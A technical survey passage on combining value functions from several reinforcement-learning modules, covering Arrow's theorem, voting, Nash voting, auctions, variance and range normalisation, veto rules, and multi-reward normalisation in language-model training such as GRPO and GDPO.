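Forage beats graze by two votes to one, graze beats shelter, and shelter beats forage. If the arbitrator chooses forage from the three and graze then becomes unavailable, shelter wins the remaining vote. The agent's choice has changed because it lost an action it was not going to take. Whichever of the three actions it chooses, removing one of the others can change the choice in this way. Arrow proved that every other rule for voting on pairs also has a flaw. As *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) states the theorem, a rule for three or more options that respects unanimous preferences, is independent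 of irrelevant alternatives and never produces a cycle must be a dictatorship.

The argument depends on the constants, although the list of five properties mentions only multiplication. If constants are allowed to matter, an arbitrator can have all five properties. One such arbitrator scores each action by the number of modules that give it a positive Q-value minus the number that give it a negative one. It chooses the action with the highest score and breaks ties in favour of the action that Food values most. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, and each action's score depends only on its own values. An action that every module prefers can't score lower than any other, and it wins any tie. Food can be outvoted, so it is not a dictator. In the rabbit's table, forage scores 1 and the other three actions score 3, so Food breaks the tie and the rabbit grazes.

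This loophole has little practical use, because a borrowed module's zero point is no more trustworthy than its unit. Giving the earlier bonus of 2 per step to Safety instead of Rest would raise Safety's value for foraging from −1 to 4. All four actions would then tie, and Food's values would lead the rabbit to forage. The theorem applies to any arbitrator that must ignore such bonuses as well as units.

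The rules described so far all have universality and unanimity, and each gives up at least one of the other three properties:

| Rule | Scale invariance | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Non-dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | no | yes | yes |
| Highest Q-value | no | yes | yes |
| Smallest worst regret | no | no | yes |
| Plurality | yes | no | yes |
| Borda count | yes | no | yes |
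| Always obey Food | yes | yes | no |

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out an arbitrator that works with any modules, but most designers only need one that works with the modules they have. If the same team wrote all the modules and used comparable rewards, scale invariance is unnecessary, and the sum rule has the other four properties. Simpkins and Isbell say that all earlier applications of modular reinforcement learning were built this way.

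Knowing the modules can also make universality unnecessary. Suppose the actions are speeds, and each of three modules values one speed most and other speeds less the further they are from it. The middle of the three top-valued speeds then beats any other speed in a majority vote. The middle module and the module with the lowest top-valued speed both vote against any higher speed, and the same reasoning applies to lower speeds. Majority voting cannot produce a cycle here, so the arbitrator can ignore the units of the modules' values without making one module a dictator. The rabbit's four actions have no such natural order.

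Giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives matters even for a robot whose set of actions never changes. Under the Borda count, as under smallest worst regret, an error in the value of an unused action can change what the robot does. Bhat and colleagues preferred to relax non-dictatorship, with a "benevolent dictator" that has its own goal and decides which module to obey.

Another possible escape is for the agent to draw a module at random at each step and take that module's preferred action. Ecoffet and Lehman explain that this does not count as a dictatorship, because nobody knows in advance which module will be drawn. But the agent will never choose a compromise that no module ranks first. If one module values three actions at 0, 99 and 100, and another values them at 100, 99 and 0, the agent will never choose the middle action, even though it is nearly the best for both. The rabbit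 would forage, flee or shelter with equal probability, and would never graze.

Repeated draws can also be dangerous. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine that only a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours an action that shuts down the Internet forever. If the agent draws a theory at every step, the probability that it takes this action within 1,000 steps is about 63%. Drawing once and keeping the result would avoid the repetition, but they doubt that this is practical, because many teams may deploy many agents and every change in the credences would require a new draw.

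### Exaggeration

Simpkins and Isbell write that independence of irrelevant alternatives stops a module from influencing the agent's choice by misreporting its preferences. The sum rule is a counterexample because it has that property, yet the rabbit would forage if Food reported its values multiplied by four.

Rankings reduce the room for exaggeration but don't eliminate it. Suppose the arbitrator uses the Borda count and breaks ties in favour of the action Food ranks higher. Rest can report the ranking shelter, flee, forage, graze instead of its true one. Graze then falls from 6 points to 4, shelter and flee tie at 5, and the rabbit shelters, which is Rest's first choice. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* states the general result that, with at least three possible outcomes, any deterministic voting rule without payments either is a dictatorship or gives some voter a reason to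 misreport in some situation.

Exaggeration is not a threat when the modules learn by Q-learning or Sarsa, because their training makes their values more accurate and ignores how those values affect the arbitrator's choice. It becomes a problem when a designer trains the modules to vote and makes each module's reward depend on the outcome. This training is attractive because the modules can learn to vote more strongly when they have more at stake, without the designer having to compare their units. To discourage exaggeration, the designer must then penalize strong votes.

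### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman use a budget. They want each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the scale of its rewards, and propose a method they call Nash voting:

1. At the start of an episode, every theory receives the same budget.
2. At each step, every theory gives each action a number, which may be negative to vote against it.
3. The arbitrator multiplies each theory's votes by its credence, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.
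4. Each theory pays for its votes, whether or not it got its way. The cost is the sum of their absolute values.
5. If a theory's votes cost more than it has left, the arbitrator scales them down to fit, and that theory has no more votes until the episode ends.

Each theory is a separate neural network trained by reinforcement learning to maximize its own reward. The networks learn against each other, with the aim of reaching a Nash equilibrium, in which no theory could increase its reward by changing only its own votes. Because the budget can be used only for voting, multiplying a theory's rewards by ten doesn't change which votes are best for it, so the method is scale invariant.

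Ecoffet and Lehman give each theory the same voting budget and multiply its votes by its credence, so that splitting a theory into versions that want the same action doesn't change the result. This matters to anyone who divides an agent into modules. Suppose casting n votes costs n², and deontology has a credence of 40% and utilitarianism 60%. If credence set the budgets, deontology could cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes and utilitarianism √0.6 ≈ 0.77, so utilitarianism would win. But if deontology were split into two such versions with 20% each, together they would cast 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes and win.

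The tests use small grid versions of the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in moral philosophy. A trolley moves one square to the right at each step, towards X people on the track, where X varied from 1 to 10 during training. If the agent is on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns and hits one bystander instead. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm that the agent causes.

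| Theory | Switch (hits 1) | Do nothing (hits X) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won whatever X was, which Ecoffet and Lehman call stakes insensitivity. As X grows, a smaller credence in utilitarianism should be enough for the agent to use the switch. The credence-weighted sum of the values does respond to the stakes. At X = 10, it favours switching if the credence in utilitarianism is above 10%. However, writing deontology's −1 as −10 raises this threshold to about 53%, even though deontology's preferences stay the same.

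A second grid adds a large man whom the agent can push onto the track to stop the trolley. The switch now leads to two people:

| Theory | Push (hits 1) | Switch (hits 2) | Do nothing (hits X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is the natural compromise when X is large and the credences are about equal. Under Nash voting, however, the agent never switched, apart from minor artefacts. It either pushed the man or did nothing, depending on which theory had the higher credence.

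Both failures follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose the two theories have credences C and 1 − C, with C above one half, and each has a budget of B. If the first theory spends its whole budget on its favourite action, that action leads every other by CB. The second theory can vote against that action, for another one, or both, but it can reduce the lead by at most (1 − C)B, which is less than CB. In an episode with a single decision, saving votes has no value, so the first theory spends everything and its favourite always wins.

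Ecoffet and Lehman made each failure milder by changing one condition. They ran two trolley problems in a row with a single voting budget for both, and X for the second was unknown during the first. The agent's first decision then depended somewhat on the stakes, because the network for a theory with little to lose saved its budget for later. To encourage compromise, they trained each network against opponents whose goal varied at random among utilitarianism, deontology and an altered deontology that counts the switch as worse than the push. Because the opponent's goal was hidden, a network couldn't compute exactly which votes would beat it, and in later tests the agent sometimes chose the switch.

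Having more than two voters may also help, although all the grids had two. If the rabbit's three modules have equal weight, any two can outvote the third. Graze is the only action that no two modules would vote to replace with the same alternative, but separately trained voters might not settle on it.

Training was unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman ran each experiment once, and where the results kept changing, they published the plot they judged most representative of the equilibrium. With two double trolley problems in a row, the votes never settled, and it is unclear whether a stable equilibrium exists. Charging the square of each vote, which economists usually prefer, made matters worse. It seemed to produce some compromises in the double trolley problem, but it also failed on a third grid, where the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man. The agent sometimes lied and then did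 not push, which is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism.

Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest, but did not test, that a theory might learn to create situations in which its opponent has a great deal at stake, so that the opponent spends its budget and loses every later vote. Their other method, variance voting, avoids tactical votes by calculating each theory's votes from its Q-values. But in a fourth grid, adding a "doomsday" action that neither theory favored changed the result of variance voting but not of Nash voting.

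### Auctions for control

In an auction, the modules bid for the right to choose the next action. *Bidding in Reinforcement Learning* describes modules that divide a sequence of decisions by bidding, without a division fixed in advance. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues designed a market where simple agents buy and sell the right to act, and where the best solution to the overall task is also a Nash equilibrium among the agents. That task has a single objective, but when modules have different goals, the payments also have to determine whose goal comes first.

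Shabadi and Mallik, whose cat-feeding robot beat Deep W-Networks, base their analysis on what they call control gain. This is the value a module can expect if it wins the auction, minus the lowest value it might receive if another module wins. If the rabbit's Q-values give the value of each outcome, the gains are:

| Module | If it wins | Lowest if it loses | Control gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 10 | 2 | 8 |
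| Safety | 8 | −1 | 9 |
| Rest | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Bidding b reduces a module's reward by ρb, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Shabadi and Mallik prove that, when this penalty applies only to the winner, the module with the largest gain gets control in any equilibrium without randomised bids, provided that its lead is greater than ρ and the maximum bid is high enough. The safety module leads by 1, which is greater than ρ, so the rabbit flees.

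If every bidder pays, there is no equilibrium with predictable bids. A module that was sure to lose would bid nothing, the leader would then lower its own bid, and the other module could overtake it. In the equilibrium with random bids, the module with the largest gain wins with probability 1 − G₂/(2G₁), where G₁ and G₂ are the two largest gains. For Safety this is 1 − 8/18, or about 56%. The rest of the time the rabbit forages, because Rest's gain is too small to make bidding worthwhile.

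The rabbit never grazes under either rule. In *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021) make this criticism of every method that gives one module complete control, and it also applies to auctions.

These auctions are also not scale invariant, because the modules pay in units of their own reward. If Safety's rewards were ten times smaller, its control gain would be 0.9, and Food would win. This caused no trouble with the cats, whose modules all had the same reward function. In a further experiment, Shabadi and Mallik deliberately used this sensitivity to scale. They gave the cats priorities from 1 to 4, with rewards in proportion, and added a module for recharging the robot's battery, whose bids they boosted according to the battery's charge. On average, when every bidder paid, the priorities of the cats fed added up to 194.56,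 compared with 111.86 for a single learner, and the battery ran flat 0.07 times instead of 3.81. However, the single learner was trained on an unweighted sum of the rewards. Weighting the rewards by urgency had raised its score from −51.59 to 51.78 in the original task, so a single learner trained with weighted rewards might have narrowed the gap.

Another of their results is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse modules. Observing the other goals raised scores only when everyone paid, although it should let a bidder avoid competing hard against a module that is going the same way. When everyone paid, modules that observed only their own cat scored 67.55, against 72.52 for modules that observed all the cats. When only the winner paid, the modules that observed only their own cat scored 55.80 against 49.44, with more variation between runs.

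### Auctions with fixed budgets

*Auction-Based Scheduling* (Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan, 2023) also uses budgets, but the winner of each auction pays its bid to the loser, so a module that keeps losing eventually has enough budget to win. The two modules' budgets always add up to 1. Each module has a goal that is either achieved or not, such as reaching a certain place, and the designer has a complete map. An algorithm uses the map to calculate each module's threshold, the share of the total budget above which the module is guaranteed to achieve its goal. If the two thresholds add up to less than 1, the designer can give each module more than its threshold, and the agent will achieve both goals.

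In one example, an agent can go left and then enter room 1 or 2, or go right and then enter room 3 or 4. The Blue module needs to reach room 1, 2 or 4, and the Red module needs to reach room 2 or 3. Blue's threshold is 1/4. It first bids 1/4 to go left, where either room meets its goal. If Red outbids it and goes right, Red's payment raises Blue's budget above 1/2, which is enough to win the next auction and enter room 4. Red's threshold is 1/2. It can bid nothing at first, because each side has a room that meets its goal, and then bid 1/2 for the second move. When the two modules run together, Blue takes the agent left and Red then chooses room 2, which meets both goals.

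The route as a whole in this example is a compromise, although no single step is. Taking turns would not guarantee that result. If Red always made the first move and Blue the second, Blue could enter room 1 or room 4, and Red would fail. The modules can also come from different authors who know nothing about each other's goals.

The thresholds are often too high for the total budget to cover both, because each is calculated for a rival that would block the module even at the expense of its own goal. In another example, each module needs 1/2 of the budget, which leaves nothing to spare. If each module can assume that the other will not act against its own interests, both thresholds fall to 1/4. Avni and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the budget can cover both modules on any map where each place has at most two exits, provided that some route achieves both goals.

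Three or more modules are much harder to handle. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026) extends the method to any number of modules, which bid whole coins, with the winner's payment divided among the others. It shows that whether a module is safe depends on how the remaining money is divided among its rivals, as well as on its own share. Suppose a module has 3 of the 11 coins and must win one of the first two auctions. If two rivals hold 4 coins each, one of them can bid 4 and win. The payment leaves the module with 5 coins and the second rival with 6, so the second rival wins the next auction. If one rival instead holds all 8 coins and wins the first auction with a bid of 4, the module has 5 coins, that rival has 4 and the other has 2, so the module wins the next auction.

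With suitable rules for ties and rounding, it is still true that either a given group of modules can guarantee its goal or the remaining modules can prevent it. Avni and Murra also give an example in which three modules have one coin each and the agent achieves all three goals. But working out which group can win is PSPACE-hard, even when the goal is just to reach a certain place. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with no time limit and memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so a fast method that works for every map is unlikely to exist.

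## Putting value functions on a common scale

Normalisation is a compromise between voting, which ignores how much each module's Q-values differ between actions, and the sum rule, which adds Q-values whose units may not be comparable. The arbitrator rescales each module's Q-values by their spread and then adds them up. This preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between a module's Q-values, but the units of its rewards no longer affect the choice.

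### Range and standard deviation

Range normalisation subtracts a module's lowest value from all its values and divides by the difference between its highest and lowest. The results run from 0 to 1. Food's values in the rabbit's state run from 2 to 10, so its 7 for grazing becomes 5/8:

| Range-normalised value | Forage | Flee | Shelter | Graze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
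| Safety | 0 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.778 |
| Rest | 0.250 | 0 | 1 | 0.750 |
| Total | 1.250 | 1 | 1.694 | 2.153 |

The rabbit grazes however Safety is scaled. If Safety's rewards were ten times larger, its row would range from −10 to 80, and grazing would still score (60 + 10)/90 = 0.778. Adding a constant bonus also leaves the score unchanged. With the plain sum, the rabbit grazed only when Safety's multiplier was between 1/7 and 4.

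Standard-deviation normalisation subtracts the module's average value and divides by its standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from that average. The standard deviations are 3.03 for Food, 3.39 for Safety and 1.58 for Rest. The totals come to −0.70 for forage, −1.32 for flee, 0.39 for shelter and 1.63 for graze, so the rabbit grazes again. Variance normalisation is another name for the same method. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and dividing by the standard deviation gives every module a variance of 1. (Dividing by the variance itself would overcorrect: a module with rewards ten times larger would end up with a tenth of its former influence.)

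### One state or many

The arbitrator can measure the spread separately in each state or average it over many states. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call the first approach narrow and the second broad.

Narrow normalisation fails at the clearing where the wolf is lying in the grass. Crossing is better by 0.1 for Food and for Rest, and worse by 105 for Safety. With two actions, normalising by the standard deviation always gives the better one a value of 1 and the worse one −1. All three modules therefore count equally, and the rabbit crosses by two to one, as it did under voting. Narrow normalisation also produces the same kind of cycles as majority voting when the agent chooses between two actions at a time, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow method of this kind can produce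 them.

Having more actions to choose from doesn't fix the problem. When the wolf is far away, Safety's values differ very little between actions, so dividing by their spread gives Safety's estimation errors as much influence as the real differences between Food's values. Voting has much the same effect.

Broad normalisation averages each module's variance over states. Suppose the rabbit spends half its time at the clearing and half in its original state. The standard deviations are then 2.14 for Food, 37.2 for Safety and 1.12 for Rest. At the clearing, going round is better by 105/37.2 = 2.82 for Safety and worse by 0.05 for Food and 0.09 for Rest, so the rabbit goes round.

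One deadly place has reduced Safety's influence everywhere else, including in the rabbit's original state. There, Safety's gap of 7 between grazing and foraging counted for 2.06 under narrow normalisation and now counts for 0.19. The rabbit still grazes, but mainly because Food and Rest together favour it.

### The case for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider people who are unsure which of several moral theories is right, when the theories share no unit of value. They want theories with equal credence to have, in some sense, an equal say in the decision. An equal say is hard to define, and they use an example to argue that giving each theory the same range of values does not achieve it.

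Sophie has a credence of 1% in a theory that forbids all lying and under which permitted acts differ little in value from one another, as do forbidden acts. Her other 99% is in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Under range normalisation, lying is about as bad on the first theory as going from the best outcome to the worst is on the second. Saving a few lives covers only a minute fraction of that distance, so Sophie must not lie, even if her credence in the first theory were only 0.000001%. Variance normalisation reduces this imbalance because a theory that sorts nearly everything into two groups has a larger variance relative to its range than one with a few remote extremes.

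They also give two formal arguments. In the first, a module's row of values is a point in space, with one coordinate per action. The points for modules that give every action the same value all lie on a straight line. The further a module's point is from this line, the more the module can influence the total. Food's point, (10, 2, 4, 7), is 6.06 from the line, twice the standard deviation of its values. With n actions, the distance is √n times the standard deviation, so giving modules equal distances also gives them equal variances.

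This argument depends on using Euclidean distance. If distance were the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument would support giving the value functions equal ranges. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that the argument is not conclusive.

The second argument adapts the idea of voting power. Suppose nobody knows yet how credence will be divided among the theories. If one theory then receives slightly more credence, the chosen option should improve, on average, by that theory's own measure. For the theories to have equal say, this improvement must be the same for each of them in normalised units, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that only variance normalisation achieves this. If one counts only the chance of changing the decision, and not how much the change is worth, the average difference between pairs of options should instead be the same for every theory. They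 find the version that counts the gain more natural, and they tentatively prefer variance normalisation because both arguments support it.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the question with all three, was less convinced. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), he points out that adding an exact copy of an option gives that option more weight in the variance but doesn't change the range. A second thicket identical to the first would lower the variance of Food's values from 9.19 to 7.84 and raise that of Rest's from 2.50 to 2.64, although the rabbit could do nothing new. The Borda count has a similar weakness.

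Armstrong also objects that variance taken over an agent's complete policies can depend on distinctions that no module cares about, such as whether a distant star's light is redder or bluer than expected. Averaging the variances within each state avoids this problem, because splitting a state into two identical ones does not change the average. Range normalisation, the simplest method, did best on Armstrong's list of formal properties, though he finds it odd that the worst possible outcome should matter so much.

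### Variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman adapted variance normalisation to an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. For each theory i, their variance voting averages the variance over the states that the agent visits:

σᵢ² = average over visited states s of (1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²

Here k is the number of actions and μᵢ(s) is the theory's average Q-value in state s. The arbitrator then weights each theory by its credence Cᵢ:

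choose the action a that maximises Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

The constant ε, one millionth in their experiments, prevents division by zero when a theory assigns every action the same value in every state. Subtracting μᵢ(s) doesn't affect the choice, because it shifts every action's value by the same amount. Once the variances have settled, the rule is a weighted sum that weights each theory by about Cᵢ/σᵢ, and an action always scores higher than another if every theory assigns it a higher value.

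Summed Q-values have to reflect what the combined agent will do, so Ecoffet and Lehman train them with Sarsa. When they used Q-learning on the grid with the guard, the agent often lied and then did not push the man, because Q-learning calculated utilitarianism's value for lying as if utilitarianism would also control the next step.

Variance voting corrected both of Nash voting's failures on these grids. It chose the compromise when the credences were similar, and it responded to the number of people at risk. Writing deontology's penalty as −10 instead of −1 did not change its decisions.

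The arbitrator responds to the stakes because it averages each theory's variance over states. In the simple trolley problem, treated as a single decision, suppose the number of people on the track, X, is spread evenly between 1 and 10. Under utilitarianism, the two actions differ in value by X − 1, and the variance of their values averages 6.75, giving a standard deviation of 2.60. Under deontology, they always differ by 1, and the standard deviation is 0.5. Using the switch then requires a credence in utilitarianism of about 84% when X is 2, but only 37% when X is 10. If the arbitrator normalised each case separately, the threshold would be 50% whatever X was.

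The networks also take the credences as input, so a designer can change the credences later without retraining. This requires an extra network to predict each theory's variance, because new credences change how the agent acts and therefore the states over which the variance is averaged.

### When the spread depends on the policy

That dependence can prevent learning from converging. Ecoffet and Lehman give an example with two theories of equal credence. In the first state, the two actions are worth 0 and 100 under theory 1, and 100 and 0 under theory 2. Each action leads to a different second state, where the same action is best under both theories but the stakes differ between them.

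Suppose the agent takes the first action, which theory 2 prefers. Both theories have a variance of 2,500 in the first state. In the next state, theory 1's variance is 4 and theory 2's is 100, so their average variances are 1,252 and 1,300. Because theory 1's average is lower, its values count for slightly more, and the agent should switch to the second action, which theory 1 prefers. But the second action leads to a state where the two variances are swapped, so theory 2's values then count for slightly more and the agent should switch back.

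Taking each action half the time would be stable. Ecoffet and Lehman outlined an algorithm that might learn such a mixture but did not test it. The variances converged in their experiments, although the agent's decisions on the grid with the guard kept oscillating around an equilibrium.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would average over the situations that a decision-maker thought possible at the outset, which later choices do not change. A fixed set of states would end the switching in this example, but the designer would have to choose the set, and a module's influence would depend partly on states the agent never visits.

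### The doomsday action

Like the Borda count, normalisation gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives. The "doomsday" action that Ecoffet and Lehman added to the simple trolley problem, which harms a great many people, shows how much this can matter. With five people on the track, the values are:

| Theory | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 | −300 |
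| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Suppose the credence in utilitarianism is 60% and the arbitrator normalises within this one state. Without the doomsday action, utilitarianism has a standard deviation of 2 and a gap of 4 between switching and doing nothing, so its weighted gap is 0.6 × 4/2 = 1.2 in favour of switching. Deontology has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a gap of 1, so its weighted gap is 0.4 × 1/0.5 = 0.8 in favour of doing nothing. The agent uses the switch because 1.2 is larger than 0.8.

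Adding the doomsday action raises utilitarianism's standard deviation to 140 and deontology's to 4.5. The weighted gaps become 0.6 × 4/140 = 0.017 for switching and 0.4 × 1/4.5 = 0.089 for doing nothing, so the agent now lets the trolley hit five people. Both theories rank doomsday last, and their values for the other two actions have not changed. The agent would need a credence in utilitarianism of about 89% to use the switch. Range normalisation also reverses the choice, with weighted gaps of 0.008 for switching and 0.04 for doing nothing.

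In the grid experiments, where the variance was an average over many states, adding the doomsday action also changed many decisions from switching to doing nothing, even though the agent never chose doomsday.

The same arithmetic can weaken a normalised safety module. A robot on a balcony can always drive over the edge. No module ranks that action first, but the safety module gives it by far the lowest value. This widens the module's spread of values, so normalisation reduces its influence over every ordinary decision.

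In this case the arbitrator could delete any action that every theory ranks below some other action. Ecoffet and Lehman reply that a third theory that favours doomsday would bring the doomsday action back into the calculation, even if that theory had only a tiny credence. They suggest measuring the spread only over actions that the agent actually takes, but leave this for later work.

### Setting the weights on purpose

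Humphrys considered a similar scaling for W-learning and rejected it, because a designer could then no longer strengthen a module by multiplying its rewards. Multiplying the rewards increases the module's regret and the standard deviation of its Q-values by the same factor, so dividing the regret by the standard deviation gives the same result as before. Humphrys objected that this fixes the modules' relative strengths, whatever the designer does to the rewards. One module may still be stronger than another, because its scaled regrets may be larger.

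An agent can apply weights after normalising, as Ecoffet and Lehman do with credences. With range-normalised values, the rabbit flees only if Safety's weight is more than about 6.2 times that of each other module. The threshold for the plain sum was 4, but that number depended on the units Safety's designer chose for its rewards. After normalising, a weight has the same meaning whatever units each module's designer chose.

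Normalisation does not determine the weights, so the designer still has to choose them. Equal weights are also a choice, since giving full weight to each of two modules with nearly the same goal doubles that goal's influence.

### Several rewards in language-model training

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train one model on several rewards, such as one for correct answers and one for short answers. The training method merges the rewards into a single signal that adjusts one network, so no arbitrator compares separate values when the finished model answers a question. Experiments with these methods still test the benefits and drawbacks of rescaling, on a larger scale than any trolley grid.

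A common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the method adds up each response's rewards to get a total, R. It then calculates the response's advantage:

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation over the group of responses. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because GRPO adds the rewards into R before normalising, a reward with large values can dominate R.

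*GDPO*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, reverses the order. It normalises each reward rᵢ within the group and then adds the results, with optional weights:

A = Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − mean of rᵢ) / (standard deviation of rᵢ)

A further step rescales the advantages over the whole batch of prompts, so that they do not grow with the number of rewards.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep GRPO's numerator and change only what it is divided by:

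A = (R − mean of R) / (√(Σₗ Σₘ ρₗₘ) + ε)

Here ρₗₘ is the correlation between rewards l and m across the group, which is 1 when l and m are the same reward. A reward that does not vary within the group adds nothing to the sum. The divisor therefore reflects how closely the rewards rise and fall together, but not their size.

*GDPO* illustrates the difference between the first two methods with a group of two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. Suppose the first response earns nothing. These are the second response's advantages, leaving out the batch step and ε, with a third case in which one reward is worth 10:

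| Second response earns | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward of 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Both rewards, 1 and 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Both rewards, 10 and 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.75 |

GRPO gives the same advantage for earning one reward as for earning two. GDPO gives different advantages in these two cases, and expressing a reward in a larger unit does not affect them. CorrGRPO gives the same advantage in both cases, because perfectly correlated rewards double its divisor, and the larger unit still affects its results.

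Hu and colleagues show that, for any one prompt, CorrGRPO changes the model in the same direction as GRPO and alters only the size of the step. It therefore doesn't put rewards on a common scale, and a reward that outweighs the others in R still does so afterwards. Hu and colleagues are concerned with GRPO's divisor, which is the square root of a total variance. In their example of four responses and three rewards, the variance of one large reward makes up 91.1% of that total, although that reward is only weakly related to the other two.

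CorrGRPO still outperformed GRPO and GDPO when Hu and colleagues trained models to write programs using seven rewards. On 228 test problems, their largest model solved 15.79% after GRPO, 16.23% after GDPO and 24.12% after CorrGRPO. Averaged over four sets of problems, the figures were 47.28%, 48.88% and 51.49%. CorrGRPO also had the best average at the three smaller model sizes, where GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Since CorrGRPO does not change the balance between rewards, the gain must come from how strongly each prompt counts in training. A better score after a change of normalisation therefore does not prove that the rewards needed a common scale.

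*GDPO* reports clearer benefits in its own tests. In the first, a small model learned to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.81% with GDPO and 30.18% with GRPO, and the format was correct in 80.66% of cases with GDPO and 76.33% with GRPO. In the second, a larger model learned to solve mathematical problems within a length limit. On AIME contest problems, it got 53.1% right with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO, and exceeded the limit in 0.2% of answers with GDPO and 2.1% with GRPO. When models were trained on programming with three rewards, programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, though GDPO's had fewer bugs and its answers were less often too long.

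Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) applied GDPO to image captioning in *BalCapRL*, with continuous rewards from 0 to 1 for accuracy, completeness and good English. They prove that, if the other responses stay the same, GRPO's advantage depends only on a caption's total reward, so an accurate but clumsy caption gets the same advantage as a fluent but less accurate one with the same total. They too report better results with GDPO than with GRPO.

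### Normalising noise

All these gains depend on rewards that measure something real. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each reward as a response's true quality plus noise. If the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the spread in their rewards is noise, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges it. Two responses that score 0.50 and 0.51 get advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, the same advantages they would get if they had scored 0 and 1. Errors in the safety estimates in the empty field grow in the same way.

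Li and colleagues tested this by removing the division from GRPO. The quality reward came from a neural network trained to predict people's preferences, and its scores are often close together. Without the division, the model's win rate rose from 48.74% to 52.57% on one standard test and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative writing test. The division made little difference on mathematical problems, where an answer is either right or wrong.

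*GDPO* found nearly the opposite in the tool-calling task, where GRPO without the division produced the required format in 0% of cases. The rewards there came from fixed checks on the output, so they contained little of the noise that concerns Li and colleagues. Neither experiment normalised a noisy reward separately and then added it to a reliable one. This would probably go badly, because GDPO's formula gives both rewards the same spread in every group where both vary.

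Li and colleagues multiply quality by diversity instead of adding them, so the two don't need a common unit. Scaling one factor up tenfold for every response makes every product ten times larger, which leaves the responses in the same order. Multiplying did slightly better than adding normalised rewards on two of three measures and slightly worse on the third. Adding a constant to one factor can still change the order, however, so someone has to choose where zero is on each scale. Li and colleagues rescale diversity to lie between 0 and 1.

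*GDPO* also tested the reply to Humphrys, that a designer can set the weights after normalising. Meeting the length limit was much easier than solving the mathematics, and the model learned it first and gave fewer correct answers as a result. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers were too long. The model clearly followed the limit less strictly only when the weight was 0.25. Normalising gives two goals equal spreads but does not make them equally easy to learn, so a weight has to compensate for that difference before it can express a priority.

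Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. A short wrong answer got no reward, so the model could no longer make up for mistakes by being brief. Accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

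## Rules that give a module a veto or priority on purpose

At the clearing where the wolf lies in the grass, crossing lowers Safety's value by 105 and raises Food's and Rest's by 0.1 each. The rabbit crosses if the modules vote and goes round if their values are added. But adding the values keeps the rabbit safe only because Safety's rewards happen to be on a large enough scale. If they were a thousand times smaller, Safety's loss would be 0.105 and the rabbit would cross. It would also cross if 1,100 other modules each had 0.1 to gain. A designer who wants certain losses to outweigh any number of small gains can give a module a veto or priority over the others.

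### The lowest raw value

The simplest such rule judges each action by the module that values it least:

choose the action a that maximises minᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

The lowest values in the rabbit's table are −1 for forage, 2 for flee, 3 for shelter and 5 for graze, so the rabbit grazes. At the clearing, the lowest values are −100 for crossing and 2.9 for going round, so it goes round, and no number of small gains from crossing could change that. The rule also respects independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding the option to raid the wolf's den, which has a lowest value of −5, doesn't change the other actions' scores.

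Humphrys compares the rule to the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which judges a society by its worst-off member, and points out that a module whose values are always low takes control, even if no action would raise them much. For example, if a constant penalty lowered all of Rest's values by 20, the rabbit would shelter, and Food and Safety would have no influence. Smallest worst regret does not have this flaw.

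Under this rule, Safety's rewards must be smaller for the rabbit to flee, whereas under the sum rule they must be larger. If Safety's row is multiplied by anything below 1/3, its positive values become low enough to determine the choice, and the rabbit flees. If the row is multiplied by ten, the rabbit grazes.

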